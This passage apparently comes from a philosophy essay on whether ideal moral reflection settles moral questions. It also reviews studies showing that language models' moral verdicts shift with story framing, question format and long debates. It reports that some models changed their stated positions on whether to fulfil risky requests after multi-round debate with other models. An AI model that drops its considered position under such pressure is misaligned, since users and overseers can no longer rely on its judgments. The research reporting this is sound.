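If ideal reflection left only cases like Switch and Loop open, most moral questions would still have an answer. The word "bald" is useful even though some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not, and a theory of rightness could likewise accept that some acts are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. The experiments make this kind of openness plausible, because the verdicts that change are mostly those about which people disagree and feel unsure, and simple principles can support either answer. But a change in verdicts over a few minutes of a questionnaire does not show that a difference would survive ideal reflection.

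It would matter more if reflection left the weight of principles open, because the same weights apply to many decisions. Someone who ends up slightly more averse to causing harm may judge assisted dying, military action and medical trials differently, though she considered none of them when her weights settled. Lyu and colleagues' experiment is evidence that such weights can move in opposite directions, but it does not show where they would settle once a person had heard both sides.

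The experiments give no evidence that reflection could lead the same person to entirely different moral outlooks. Nearly everyone condemned the surgeon who takes a patient's organs, and the chatbots did not make anyone indifferent to killing. The simulations in which every sentence remained open started from all possible combinations of commitments, including ones that no one is likely to hold.

The experiments are also too short to rule out this deeper kind of openness. A chance meeting can change where a person lives, what she reads and who her friends are for decades. In Carlsmith's example, a man follows a new partner to another state, reads her favourite philosophers and starts spending time with libertarians. Differences this large might lead to different outlooks even after long reflection. But they would not show that order matters on its own, because the meeting changes what a person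 learns and whom she loves, as well as the order in which she considers things.

### Having AI systems carry out the reflection

Yudkowsky's proposal has a machine do the extrapolation, and a more modest version would ask a language model to work out what Clara would conclude if she thought for longer. Recent studies have found that language models' moral verdicts also depend on how someone presents a case and on what the model has just processed, although a machine does not get tired or attached to its first answer in the way that people do.

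van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 everyday conflicts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They rewrote each story in several ways and had four models say who was at fault. Minor edits, such as changing the weather, reversed or altered 7.5 percent of the verdicts, which is about as often as the models disagreed with themselves when they judged the same text again. Retelling the story from a different point of view, for example in the third person, changed 24.3 percent. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten stories and agreed that every one kept the central conflict. Changes were most common in ambiguous cases, especially those where the model had at first blamed nobody.

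The format of the question mattered even more. Two structured formats, which differed in details such as whether the model explained itself before giving a verdict, produced the same verdict 67.6 percent of the time. Adding a third format, in which the model gave free-form advice, lowered agreement across all formats to 35.7 percent. Some of the added disagreement may come from sorting the advice into categories, since two human readers agreed on the category for only about two-thirds of a sample.

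Models also change their positions over a long session. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models from different companies debate moral dilemmas and whether to fulfil risky requests. After ten rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5 had shifted its stated position in 54.7 percent of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9 percent. These figures are probably higher than they would be for moral questions in general, because the study deliberately used questions on which models often disagree. Without any debate, xAI's Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its answers to political questions after reading long texts by political and historical figures.

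Newer models may be steadier, and some of these shifts may be reasonable responses to what the model read. Researchers can also restart an AI system as often as they like, give each copy the same cases and arguments in a different order, and count the different final views, which they cannot do with a human being like Clara. But if all the copies agreed, this might be because they share the same training, so their agreement would not show whether Clara would have reached that view, or whether she would have reached the same view in every order.
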